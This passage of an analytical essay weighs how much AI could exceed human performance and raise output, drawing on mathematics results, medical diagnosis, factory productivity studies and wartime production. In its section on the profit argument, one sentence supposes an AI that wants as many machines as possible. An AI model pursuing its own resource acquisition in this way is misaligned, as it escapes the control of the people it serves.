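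The stakes were small and the human persuaders had no professional training, so the experiment doesn't fully make the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor intended. The quiz-takers also never chose to harm themselves, since they thought the wrong answer was right. But fraud usually works the same way: an employee who gives a password to a convincing impostor believes he is helping a colleague. The evidence so far is somewhat against the prediction if it includes this kind of deception, but the quiz hardly tests the prediction if it covers only people who knowingly act against their interests.

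### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best measurements of how far AI can surpass people at difficult intellectual work. A proof is either correct or incorrect, and a computer can check it line by line once it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Mathematicians also keep long lists of statements they have tried and failed to prove.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, so this pace, if it lasted a full year, would be sixteen times the record. djbinder, who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

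The 100 problems are those that papers mention most often. Anyone can reproduce such a ranking without relying on a panel's taste, but it favours problems with long histories and memorable names. A question that would transform a small field may rank well below a famous puzzle. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, whose tiers of significance are instead based on mathematicians' opinions. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), AI models compared problems in pairs and judged their importance, including how central each is to its field and how famous it is.

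The surge also appears on that list. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the problems included 90 of ProofAtlas's 500. The two rankings are not independent, since both count fame, but 90 problems in one day is too many to explain by the choice of list.

Dates can also distort a count like this. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 of them from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone noticing. This is most likely to happen with obscure problems. A proof of one of the 100 most-discussed problems would rarely go unnoticed for long, so the error in djbinder's count is probably small.

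### More theorems or better ones

Some of the gain is in quantity. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. The higher figure is around two months' pay for a junior researcher in the United States. OpenAI said that finding the solutions to an earlier batch of ten major problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model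 Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The ability to search many candidates quickly might by itself explain AI's counterexamples, since a single counterexample disproves a general statement. But counterexamples made up only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they accounted for a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of what AI proved was general, and brute search seldom produces a general proof.

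The work on the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of an improvement in quality. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function that govern how the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip one unit wide, and the hypothesis states that they all sit on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side. djbinder recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. Extra human effort had failed to prove it for more than a century and a half, so it fits the exception that Grace allows for problems too hard for any human.

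People were apparently close to having the necessary ideas. The October proof contains a new technique, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Another paper in the same release proved that no computer program can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no program can do this for whole-number solutions. To extend the result to fractions, they wanted a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The AI's proof does not use such a formula. Both cases suggest that people were limited partly by their ability to find and combine ideas already within reach, which looks more like Grace's clumsy methods than a shortage of raw material.

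### What the count leaves out

At the present rate, the remaining 68 of the 100 problems would be solved in another year or so. Mathematicians can always pose more, but Tao (2026) warns that good problems could become scarce. He compares the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by sea. Anyone can ask for some distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. A good problem is just hard enough, given known methods, that attempting it reveals something. If AI uses up such problems faster than mathematicians find them, the faster rate of discovery in 2026 won't last. AI might also learn to pose good problems, which would ease the shortage.

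There is an older dispute about whether theorems are the right thing to count. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes the second-best theorem of his career as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Counting proofs in such a case credits the easy step and misses most of the achievement. People's understanding may have grown much less in October than the 722 papers suggest, because somebody still has to read them, and the one on the zeta function alone is 199 pages long.

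The practical gains are also still to come. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he says he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 would find new things to do with them, some useful. He adds that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. The slow reading of human mathematicians would then no longer cause delays.

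Mathematics was always likely to show large gains early, because an AI can test a proposed proof on the computer it runs on, and a thousand failed attempts use few resources. A chemist has to make the compound, and a drug company has to wait to see what happens to patients. We therefore can't use djbinder's count to estimate how much faster experimental science could go, but it makes it harder to argue that people were near the limit of what thought alone can achieve.

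djbinder also draws a contrast with Go, the board game in which machines overtook the best professionals a decade ago. Go is a contest between people, so the professionals could carry on playing one another however strong the machines became. Mathematics is cumulative, and once anyone proves a theorem it stays proved. In Grace's terms, a better Go program only changes who wins, whereas a better mathematician leaves everyone with more than they had.

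### Diagnosing patients

Medical diagnosis is closer to ordinary professional work. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

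Diagnostic accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so even a perfect system could name the right illness only 2.8 times as often as these physicians did on the hard cases. MAI-DxO already managed 2.3 times. The gain looks larger if we count mistakes, which are what matter for a patient with a treatable disease. The AI made about three-quarters fewer mistakes than the physicians on the hard cases and about three-fifths fewer on the emergency ones.

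The results are evidence against the idea that trained people are close to the limit in most skilled work. Most of the physicians' errors on these cases were avoidable, since another diagnostician working in the same way did not make them. But the hard cases probably overstate the AI's advantage somewhat, because a generalist would normally call in a specialist for such a patient, and the journal's cases are famous because they are unusual. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday practice, and the gap there was smaller, though still large.

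Simulated patients also leave out much of what goes wrong in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which gave away the answer in old records but was no help with a new patient. MAI-DxO had to gather its own evidence, so it is less prone to that mistake, but it could still do worse when patients forget their symptoms or a test result comes back late.

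The physicians in Microsoft's comparison had reference materials, but Narayanan and Kapoor would want to see how they did with an AI system. If doctors using MAI-DxO matched or beat it, the gap between the machine and people with good tools would disappear, even though patients would be much better off. If the doctors did worse because they kept overruling its correct diagnoses, they would be like a chess player who can hardly do better than copy the program's moves.

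## Unused capacity in today's factories and organisations

Even the lowest ceiling on output, which is what today's people and machines could produce using best current practice, is hard to estimate. One recent estimate of what AI could gain by running existing workplaces better is about 12 per cent for a typical factory, while another suggests that physical output might rise tenfold. Both draw on measurements of how much similar workplaces differ in productivity, so much of the disagreement is about how much of that difference anyone could remove.

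### How much similar factories differ

Productivity dispersion is the spread in output per unit of input among workplaces in the same industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* gives figures for 86 US manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021, measuring productivity as a plant's revenue, adjusted for price changes, per hour worked. In the average industry in 2021, a plant more productive than three-quarters of its industry sold about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as a plant more productive than only a quarter. This ratio is calculated from the average gap in the natural logarithm of productivity, which was 0.95 (e^0.95 ≈ 2.6).

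Some of that advantage comes from better equipment. A bottling plant with a fast automatic line needs few workers, but the line is also an input. Total factor productivity is a fairer measure of how well a plant uses what it has, because it divides output by all inputs combined. On that measure, the stronger plant produced about 1.7 times as much as the weaker one from the same inputs. The ratio varies a good deal between industries. In 2021 it was 1.8 for drinks makers, down from 3.3 in 2000, and 1.3 for makers of truck bodies and trailers.

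For headroom, comparing the best plants with the average is more useful. In his study of an automated economy, Binder uses the same official statistics and finds that a plant more productive than nine-tenths of its industry gets 40 to 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant.

These figures probably overstate how much other plants could gain by copying the leaders. Statisticians measure revenue rather than physical output, so a distillery whose famous name lets it charge twice as much for the same whisky looks twice as productive as its neighbour. The neighbour could copy everything it does and still not have the name. Part of the spread may also be a side effect of progress. In *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues build on the hypothesis that innovation first brings a rush of start-ups,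 whose experiments widen the gap between good and bad firms, and only later a shakeout. Equal productivity across an industry's plants might therefore mean that none of them is trying anything new.

### An experiment in Indian cotton mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) tested whether weak plants would improve if taught strong plants' methods, which statistics on dispersion can't show. The field experiment involved 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. Randomly chosen plants received free help from an international consulting firm. The consultants spent a month studying each of these plants and four more months helping its managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording why machines broke down and tracking yarn stocks. Control plants received only the month of study.

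Productivity in the plants that received the full treatment rose by 17 per cent in the first year. They wove less faulty cloth and tied up less money in stock. The researchers estimated that the extra profit would have covered the market price of the consulting within about a year. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more plants.

Because the researchers assigned the help at random, the result is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between firms that chose their own methods. But the experiment was small and covered one industry where management was often poor, so a well-run German car plant would presumably gain less. On the other hand, an AI that watched every loom all year could provide much more help than five months of advice.

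When the researchers went back nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control group. Firms most often blamed the departure of managers and a shortage of directors' time. AI managers could help with both problems, since a firm can keep a copy of its software when a manager leaves and can run more copies when its directors are busy.

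### Workers and machines in the wrong firms

An economy can also waste resources when every firm is doing the best it can with what it has. Suppose two workshops share 100 machines, and each one's output rises with the square root of the number of machines it uses. The first workshop produces twice as much as the second from the same number of machines, but it has only 20, while the second has 80 because of a connection at the state bank. Together they produce about 17.9 units. If they swapped allocations, they would produce about 22.4, a gain of 25 per cent with no extra effort or knowledge.

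Economists call this problem misallocation. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated its effect in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), using records from manufacturing plants to work out how much revenue an extra worker or machine would bring in at each one. In an efficient economy these amounts would be about equal, because owners would keep moving resources to wherever they earned most. The amounts varied much more in China and India than in the United States. They calculated that reducing the variation to the American level would raise total factor productivity in manufacturing by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India.

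The estimate uses American factories as the standard because a perfect allocation is probably out of reach. Mistakes in the records look like misallocation, and so does a plant that has just bought machines for orders due next year. The data are also old, ending in 2005 for China and 1994 for India. Even so, the estimate suggests that moving resources between firms might add more in a poor country than the first year of better management added in the Indian mills. It would also be harder, because a mill owner can start recording breakdowns without anyone's permission, while moving 60 machines to a competitor requires someone to sell, lend or go bankrupt.

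### Idle hours and emergency capacity

Most factories also leave their machines idle for much of the week. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2011), in *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization*, report from data ending in 2004 that by some measures American manufacturing equipment runs for as little as 55 of the 168 hours in a week. If every plant could run around the clock at the same pace, output would triple. Foss (1985) estimated that American manufacturing plants operated for about 25 per cent more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929, largely because more of them ran several shifts. According to Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, the use of equipment then began to fall in the mid-1990s.

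Capacity utilisation, the better-known official figure, makes factories look much busier. It compares actual output with the most that a plant could sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal stoppages and enough workers and materials (Pierce and Wisniewski, 2018, *Some Characteristics of the Decline in Manufacturing Capacity Utilization*). A furniture factory that normally runs one shift can therefore be near full capacity while its saws stand idle for two-thirds of the week. American manufacturers used 75.3 per cent of their capacity in March 2026 (National Association of Manufacturers, *Industrial Output Retreats as Factory Production Slips*), so using all of it would raise output by about a third.

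Manufacturers rarely come close to that. Braun, Decker and Kamal (2025) report in *Can Tariffs Spur Higher Factory Floor Utilization?* that manufacturers' utilisation averaged just over 81 per cent in the 1990s, a busy decade. They calculate that if makers of cars and light trucks returned from their 2024 rate to their 1990s rate, they would build about 1.7 million more vehicles a year, an increase of more than 15 per cent. Food producers and oil refineries would have raised output by only about 5 per cent by returning to their best rate of the previous ten years.

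The US government also asks factory managers to estimate their plant's national emergency production, the most it could expect to sustain for a year or more under emergency conditions. The emergency utilisation rate is actual production divided by this estimate, according to the Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*. The Defense Logistics Agency, which helps pay for the survey, uses the answers to judge whether industry could meet demand in various emergencies.

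In Census Bureau figures for the last quarter of 2005, makers of furniture and leather goods were producing 42 per cent of what they thought they could in an emergency, so they expected to be able to raise output about 2.4-fold. Metal producers, at 69 per cent, expected about 1.4-fold. Refineries and other makers of petroleum and coal products were producing 73 per cent of their emergency capacity and 76 per cent of their ordinary full capacity, so their emergency capacity was only slightly higher. A refinery already runs day and night, so it can't add a shift.

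These are managers' guesses about their own plants, and they could not all come true at once if the plants had to compete for the same electricians and steel. An industry with little slack also limits its customers. Furniture makers can't produce 2.4 times as many steel desks for long if steelmakers can produce only 1.4 times as much steel, unless they use up stocks, import more or switch to wood. Longer hours could probably raise total physical output by much less than threefold, and perhaps by less than twofold, though only a war or similar crisis really tests such estimates.

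### The tenfold estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a much larger gain from AI that directs human workers. They describe a period in which AI can do mental work but robots can't yet do most manual jobs. Workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them work and give each of them specific advice. It would use the same data to redesign production across whole factories and coordinate large projects. This could come early because it would require no new machinery beyond the sensors and computers, although they note that it might reduce workers' freedom.

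They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and another twofold gain from office workers who switch to manual jobs to get twelve, which they round to about ten. They call the whole paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of these gains.

The twofold gain for workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation better than average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average in that study and 1.9 times in a similar one. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Such workers are exceptional partly because they know what to do next, which an AI could tell anyone through an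 earpiece. Strength, steady hands and years of practice are much harder to pass on. Davidson and Hadshar round up to two partly because an AI might also find methods that no worker has thought of.

The estimate of a threefold gain for firms is based on three papers about differences in firms' productivity. Raising an average firm by two standard deviations, to about the level of the best firm in 44, would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Official American figures fall within or near that range. Assuming a bell curve and weighting plants by size, two standard deviations correspond to about a twofold difference in total factor productivity and a fourfold difference in output per hour. The fourfold figure is too high for this purpose because it includes the advantage of better machines, which take time to build.

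Multiplying the gains for workers and firms also counts part of the advantage twice. Well-run firms train their people better and attract better applicants, so part of the gap between firms comes from differences between their workers. In a later calculation of how fast the number of robots could grow, Davidson and Hadshar reduce their combined factor from six to between two and four, though they do so because new factories are hard to build quickly.

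The last twofold gain is unsourced. It requires as many people to move from desk jobs to manual work as already do manual work, which is conceivable in a rich country but impossible in one where most people already work with their hands. Doubling the workforce also wouldn't double output if the equipment stayed the same. By a common rule of thumb, output rises with the two-thirds power of labour when the stock of machines is fixed, so twice as many workers would produce about 1.6 times as much. A second shift could use machines that now stand idle at night, which makes a doubling plausible for furniture but not for refineries, which have few idle hours.

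The table compares their figures with a more cautious set, which counts only one standard deviation for workers, a third of the gap between firms (on a logarithmic scale), and the rule of thumb for extra labour.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.4 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Combined | 12, rounded to about 10 | About 2.7 |

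The evidence fits a two- to fourfold gain better than a tenfold one. The tenfold estimate holds only if every factor is near the top of its range and the factors are independent of one another. The cautious figures could be too low if AI found much better ways to organise work, but even nearly tripling the world's physical output would be an enormous change.

### Why Binder expects so much less

Binder also estimates how much AI could gain by running every plant well, and his figure is far smaller. The gap between the average plant and one that beats nine-tenths of its industry is about 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, so closing all of it would raise output from the same inputs by about 42 per cent. But Binder counts only about a third of the gap as closable, because a 2019 study by Bloom and other co-authors found that management practices, research spending, IT spending and workers' education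 together accounted for about a third of the differences between plants. He attributes the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. A third of 0.35 is about 0.12, so the typical plant would produce about 12 per cent more.

Two choices explain most of the difference between Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain. Davidson and Hadshar bring the average firm up to the level of the best in 44, whereas Binder brings the average plant up to the best in ten. They also treat AI as able to close nearly the whole gap. If it could close only a third, as in Binder's estimate, their threefold gain would shrink to about 1.4-fold.

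The two estimates also apply to different economies. Davidson and Hadshar describe factories full of people, where saving an hour of labour frees somebody to make something else. Binder describes an economy after full automation, in which robots and computers have made labour cheap, so using less of it gains little. He assumes that half of the 12 per cent comes from saving labour and so barely affects how fast such an economy could grow. His economy also has no human workers for an AI to train and no office staff to move to the factory floor. He counts extra running hours elsewhere in his calculation, so his 12 per cent can replace only one of Davidson and Hadshar's three factors.

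Binder's one-third share may be too low even for that factor. The four things that Bloom's team measured didn't explain the other two-thirds, but that doesn't mean nobody could change it. Some of it may consist of good habits that no questionnaire covered. The Indian experiment is more direct evidence, and its 17 per cent gain is close to Binder's figure and far below threefold. But it measured what a few months of ordinary advice could do in the first year, and an AI manager might continue to find improvements.

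### Why nobody has already done it

The strongest argument for a low ceiling on productivity is that firms seek profit. If a factory could profitably make much more, its owner would already be doing so, or a competitor would buy the factory and do it. On this view, apparent waste usually reflects a cost that outsiders have missed. For example, managers leave machines idle at night because night crews cost more than they bring in, and they leave orders unfilled because the customer won't pay enough.

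The surveys support part of this argument. Pierce and Wisniewski report that in the third quarter of 2017, over 75 per cent of American manufacturers running below full capacity gave a lack of orders as a reason. During the previous recession, the share was nearly 90 per cent. A shortage of local workers or skills came second. Most of these firms had the knowledge and equipment to make more, but not enough customers. Better management alone would have helped them sell more only by making their output cheaper.

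But the argument is about what is profitable at today's costs, which AI would change. Suppose that the goods from one shift sell for $450 more than the materials in them. The day crew costs $400, and a night crew would cost $480 because it expects extra pay. A night shift would lose $30, so the owner is right not to run one. If AI advice helped each crew make 10 per cent more and the price held, the night shift would bring in $495 after materials and make a profit of $15. A small improvement in each worker's output can therefore put a large amount of idle equipment to use. Management is also expensive at present, and a small firm that could never afford a team of consultants might well pay for software that did the same work.

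There is also good evidence that firms miss opportunities that would pay even at today's costs. The Indian mills could have recovered the price of the consulting in about a year, but they had not bought it. Many of the owners had never heard of the practices or didn't believe they would help. Bad mills survived partly because high tariffs kept foreign cloth out. Good mills grew slowly because their owners trusted only relatives to run a new plant, so the number of sons in the family limited expansion. In the United States, the size-weighted ratio between strong and weak plants in output per hour rose from 2.1 in 1987 to 2.6 in 2021. This suggests that competition does not quickly remove weak plants, although changes in prices and products may explain some of the rise.

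AI could fairly easily remove ignorance by explaining a practice to every mill owner in the country, in the owner's own language, and showing what the practice would save. It could also relieve overworked directors. By watching stock and accounts, it might make owners more willing to hire managers from outside the family.

Weak competition is harder to overcome. A protected firm with comfortable profits has little reason to buy an AI manager or follow its advice, and an AI working for the firm would have the same tariff protection and the same equipment. Protection doesn't necessarily raise factory utilisation, either. The United States raised tariffs sharply in 2025, and by August Braun and colleagues found no link between an industry's gain in protection and its rise in utilisation. Firms in more protected industries tended to report more problems with weak orders and a lack of workers.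 Braun and colleagues warn that it was early to judge and that their comparison can't establish causes.

AI would also face the regulations that hold down output today, such as planning rules, licences and limits on working hours. For example, a plan for a third shift is no use where the law forbids night work. Some of these rules protect things that production figures don't measure, such as sleep and clean air, so abolishing them would also do some harm. An AI could fill in the forms faster and find sites where the rules are less strict, but it would still need government permission.

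AI advice could only partly solve coordination failures. A sawmill may not add a shift until a furniture factory promises to buy more wood, while the factory waits for the sawmill to lower its price. Both would gain from expanding together, but neither wants to go first. An AI that advised both firms could propose a joint plan, but it could not make them agree to it. If the firms are competitors, the law may also forbid them to plan together. A single owner of the whole supply chain would avoid most of this difficulty, although large organisations have coordination problems of their own.

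The profit argument is weakest when the buyer doesn't care about profit. A government at war will pay for night shifts that no furniture company would run. An AI that wanted as many machines as possible, and could pay for them, would be in a similar position. For such buyers, the emergency figures are a better guide to a factory's maximum output than its present output is.

### A gain that comes only once

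Better management, better allocation and longer hours all bring one-time gains in the level of output. A mill that no longer weaves faulty cloth can't gain more by reducing faults, and a plant that already runs all 168 hours of the week can't run longer. Davidson and Hadshar accept that this applies to their own estimate, and say that AI-directed labour will reach a limit because people can work only so efficiently.

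A tenfold gain would equal about 75 years of growth at the 3.1 per cent that the IMF expects for 2026, and the cautious 2.7-fold gain would equal about 32 years. Either gain would take time, because firms have to install the systems and workers have to learn to use them. If the tenfold gain took ten years, it would by itself make output grow by about 26 per cent a year. People could easily mistake this for a lasting change in the growth rate, but the extra growth would end once the last workplaces caught up, unless robots had by then begun to replace the workers.

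## What wartime and other crash programmes show

Between 1940 and 1944 the United States found out how much its factories could make in an emergency, which managers can normally only guess. The government was willing to pay for almost any quantity of ships, aircraft and guns. By 1944 roughly 40 per cent of manufacturing went into munitions, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Aircraft production rose sixteenfold in those four years. Total output rose by 77 per cent, which is far more than is normal in peacetime but less than a doubling.

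### Output from 1940 to 1944

The table takes total output from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) and military aircraft deliveries from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics.

| Year | Total output (billions of 2017 dollars) | Change on the year before | Military aircraft | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,428 | | 6,028 | |
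| 1941 | 1,681 | +18% | 19,445 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 1,999 | +19% | 47,675 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 2,339 | +17% | 85,433 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 2,525 | +8% | 95,272 | 1.1 |

Total output grew by an average of about 15 per cent a year, five times the rate the IMF expects for the world in 2026. At that pace an economy doubles in a little under five years. Aircraft production grew much faster, but its growth slowed every year as the industry became larger.

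The higher growth rate didn't last. Total output fell by an eighth between 1944 and 1946, as war orders ended and soldiers went home, and in 1948 it was still below its wartime peak. Output in 1948 was nevertheless 59 per cent higher than in 1940, whereas eight years of ordinary growth at 3 per cent would have raised it by 27 per cent. The war therefore looks much more like a one-off rise in the level of output than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

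Counting aircraft understates how much the industry's output grew, because the average aircraft got heavier. Nearly half of those delivered in 1940 were trainers and only 61 were heavy bombers, while in 1944 the factories delivered more than 15,000 heavy bombers. Weight is a better measure. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, reports that monthly deliveries of airframes (the body, wings and tail) rose from about 4 million pounds at the start of 1941 to about 100 million in 1944, a 25-fold increase in a little over three years.

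### Better work in aircraft plants and shipyards

More workers and more output per worker both contributed to that increase. The main contractors employed about six times as many people in May 1944 as in January 1941, and the weight of airframes per employee rose from 21 to 96 pounds. The rise in weight per employee somewhat overstates the improvement, because it appears to count only the main contractors' own employees, and those contractors were passing more of the work to outside firms. Subcontractors and parts suppliers employed 26 per cent of the industry's workers in January 1942 and 34 per cent in May 1944. Even so, a more than fourfold gain is too large for subcontracting alone to explain.

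Shipyards improved in a similar way. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Each yard's first ships took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, but by late 1943 the yards needed only thirty days. Labour productivity rose by an average of 40 per cent a year for three years, or about 2.7-fold in all.

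Building time therefore fell roughly twice as much as the labour in each ship. In most yards, crews welded large sections together on land, moved them by rail or crane to the berth and joined them there. They usually laid another keel within a day of each launch. The yards must have had more people at work on each ship at once, or done more of the work before laying the keel. Either change lets a yard deliver more ships from the same berths, but doesn't reduce the labour each ship takes.

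For decades economists credited the gain in labour productivity to learning by doing, or people getting better with practice. In the published version of his study, Thompson (2001) added records of the yards' spending on equipment and of how well the ships held up. Estimates of how fast the yards learned depended on whether the calculation included the new equipment, and part of the gain came at the expense of quality. The shipyards are therefore a weaker example of headroom in methods, because a better method is very easy to copy while every new yard needs its own cranes, and because saving labour by building worse ships isn't a real gain.

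### The case that manufacturing got less efficient

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war. He finds that its total factor productivity rose by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) puts the fall from 1941 to 1944 at 3.7 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent in total.

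Field's main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recounts Field's peacetime example. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it had to retool its whole production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000. In 1942 much of American industry went through a similar changeover at the same time. Materials also ran short, so firms hoarded them, and production lines stopped and started.

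Field describes how every plant could improve while the sector as a whole gets worse. In the example, an economy makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at a steadily falling cost, then stops, retools and builds B-29s, whose cost starts much higher and then also falls. An observer would see costs falling at almost any moment. But over their production runs, B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s. The economy lost nothing by switching if a B-29 was worth three B-24s, but if it was worth only two, the same resources now yielded a third less value.

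Nobody knows what a B-29 was worth, because only the government bought them. Wartime officials assumed that munitions prices were flat, which makes output look higher. Field instead adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, which may be a poor guide to the price of a bomber. He accepts that his figures for individual war years are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when the economy was mostly civilian. That comparison is good evidence that the war left few lasting gains in efficiency, but weaker evidence about efficiency at the height of production. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's analysis.

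*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) avoids the price problem by counting aircraft. It uses archive records of individual production lines to compare what happened when the military suddenly wanted more of one type of aircraft than another. Higher demand did raise productivity, mostly in plants that were already close to full capacity, which improved their methods, sent work out to other firms and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mainly used that capacity instead. An early version of the study (Ilzetzki, 2021) put the productivity gain at 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra demand, so doubling demand would raise productivity by about 15 per cent.

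These findings are compatible with Field's. A production line can get better at making one aircraft while the country loses more productivity than the line gains, because factories change products and wait for rubber. The lesson for headroom is that a crash programme can improve particular processes a great deal, but rushing also lowers productivity.

### Where the extra output came from

If manufacturing didn't become more efficient, most of its extra output must have come from more people, more hours and more equipment. Some of the people had been unemployed. Rockoff puts unemployment at 10.9 per cent in May 1940 and 1.5 per cent in August 1945. That fall in unemployment would raise employment by only about 10 per cent, far less than output grew. The rest of the extra labour came from people who had been outside the labour force and from longer hours. Plants making airframes, engines and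 propellers, for instance, employed 23,000 women in January 1942 and eventually almost 500,000. Part of the growth in total output came from the armed forces themselves, since national accounts count soldiers' pay. The forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945.

The government also paid for many new factories. Field estimates that government-owned plant was equal to 8 per cent of the private stock of manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. If the private stock stayed level, manufacturers had about 39 per cent more capital in 1944 than in 1941. Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, so this increase would raise output by about 10 per cent.

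The Depression had left an unusual amount of slack in the American economy. Productivity grew by 3.05 per cent a year, so by 1941 a manufacturer could make about 44 per cent more from the same inputs than in 1929, but for most of those years there were too few customers. According to the Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle*, war spending closed the remaining gap between what the economy could make and what it did. A crash programme today would begin with less slack, because world unemployment is 4.9 per cent, less than half the American rate of May 1940.

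Switching away from consumer goods changed the mix of products more than it changed total output. Rockoff points out that Americans consumed more in every year of the war than in 1940, after adjusting for inflation, although price controls and rationing make this hard to measure. They could not buy new cars, but they bought books, cinema tickets and nights out. The car makers' factories and managers switched to war production. When employment in aircraft engine plants peaked, car companies managed half of the workers. A small industry can grow many times over this way without any growth in the economy. If it accounts for 1 per cent of output and takes over another 19 per cent from other industries, it grows twentyfold while total output stays the same.

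Firms switched back to civilian production faster than Field's emphasis on specialised equipment might suggest. Mason argues in *Guns and Ice Cream* that civilian output could not have risen by a third in 1946 unless firms had converted wartime plant to civilian use. Factory buildings and lathes were still useful by then, although most of what workers had learned about building a particular bomber was not.

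Later crash programmes have been slower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares how quickly production of various goods grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. American fighter production had been growing 1.25-fold a year, then grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Synthetic rubber production had barely been growing, then grew 4.65-fold a year, though the industry still took four years to build. American and European production of artillery shells had been flat, then grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those governments did not stop their citizens from buying cars, which probably explains part of the difference.

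### A car factory in eight months

Single projects can beat the normal pace by a wide margin. Tesla built its first Shanghai factory in about eight to ten months, depending on the source. The often-quoted figure is 168 days, which Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) gives as working days, from permits to the connection of electricity. That is nearly eight months of five-day weeks. Denain and Rivière also count eight months, from breaking ground to the first trial cars. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) gives ten months, and reports that the factory cost about 65 per cent less per unit of capacity than the company's American production line for the same car.

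Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla was only a few months faster than an ordinary Chinese project, and most of its lead over Western ones came from building in China. It also had unusual help. It quickly got land and state-bank loans, and officials approved the plans at a speed that surprised Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar. "When they want to, they can push things through very quickly," he said. The speed was repeatable, since Tesla's next plant in the same district was on course to take seven months, according to Lin-gang Special Area (2024).

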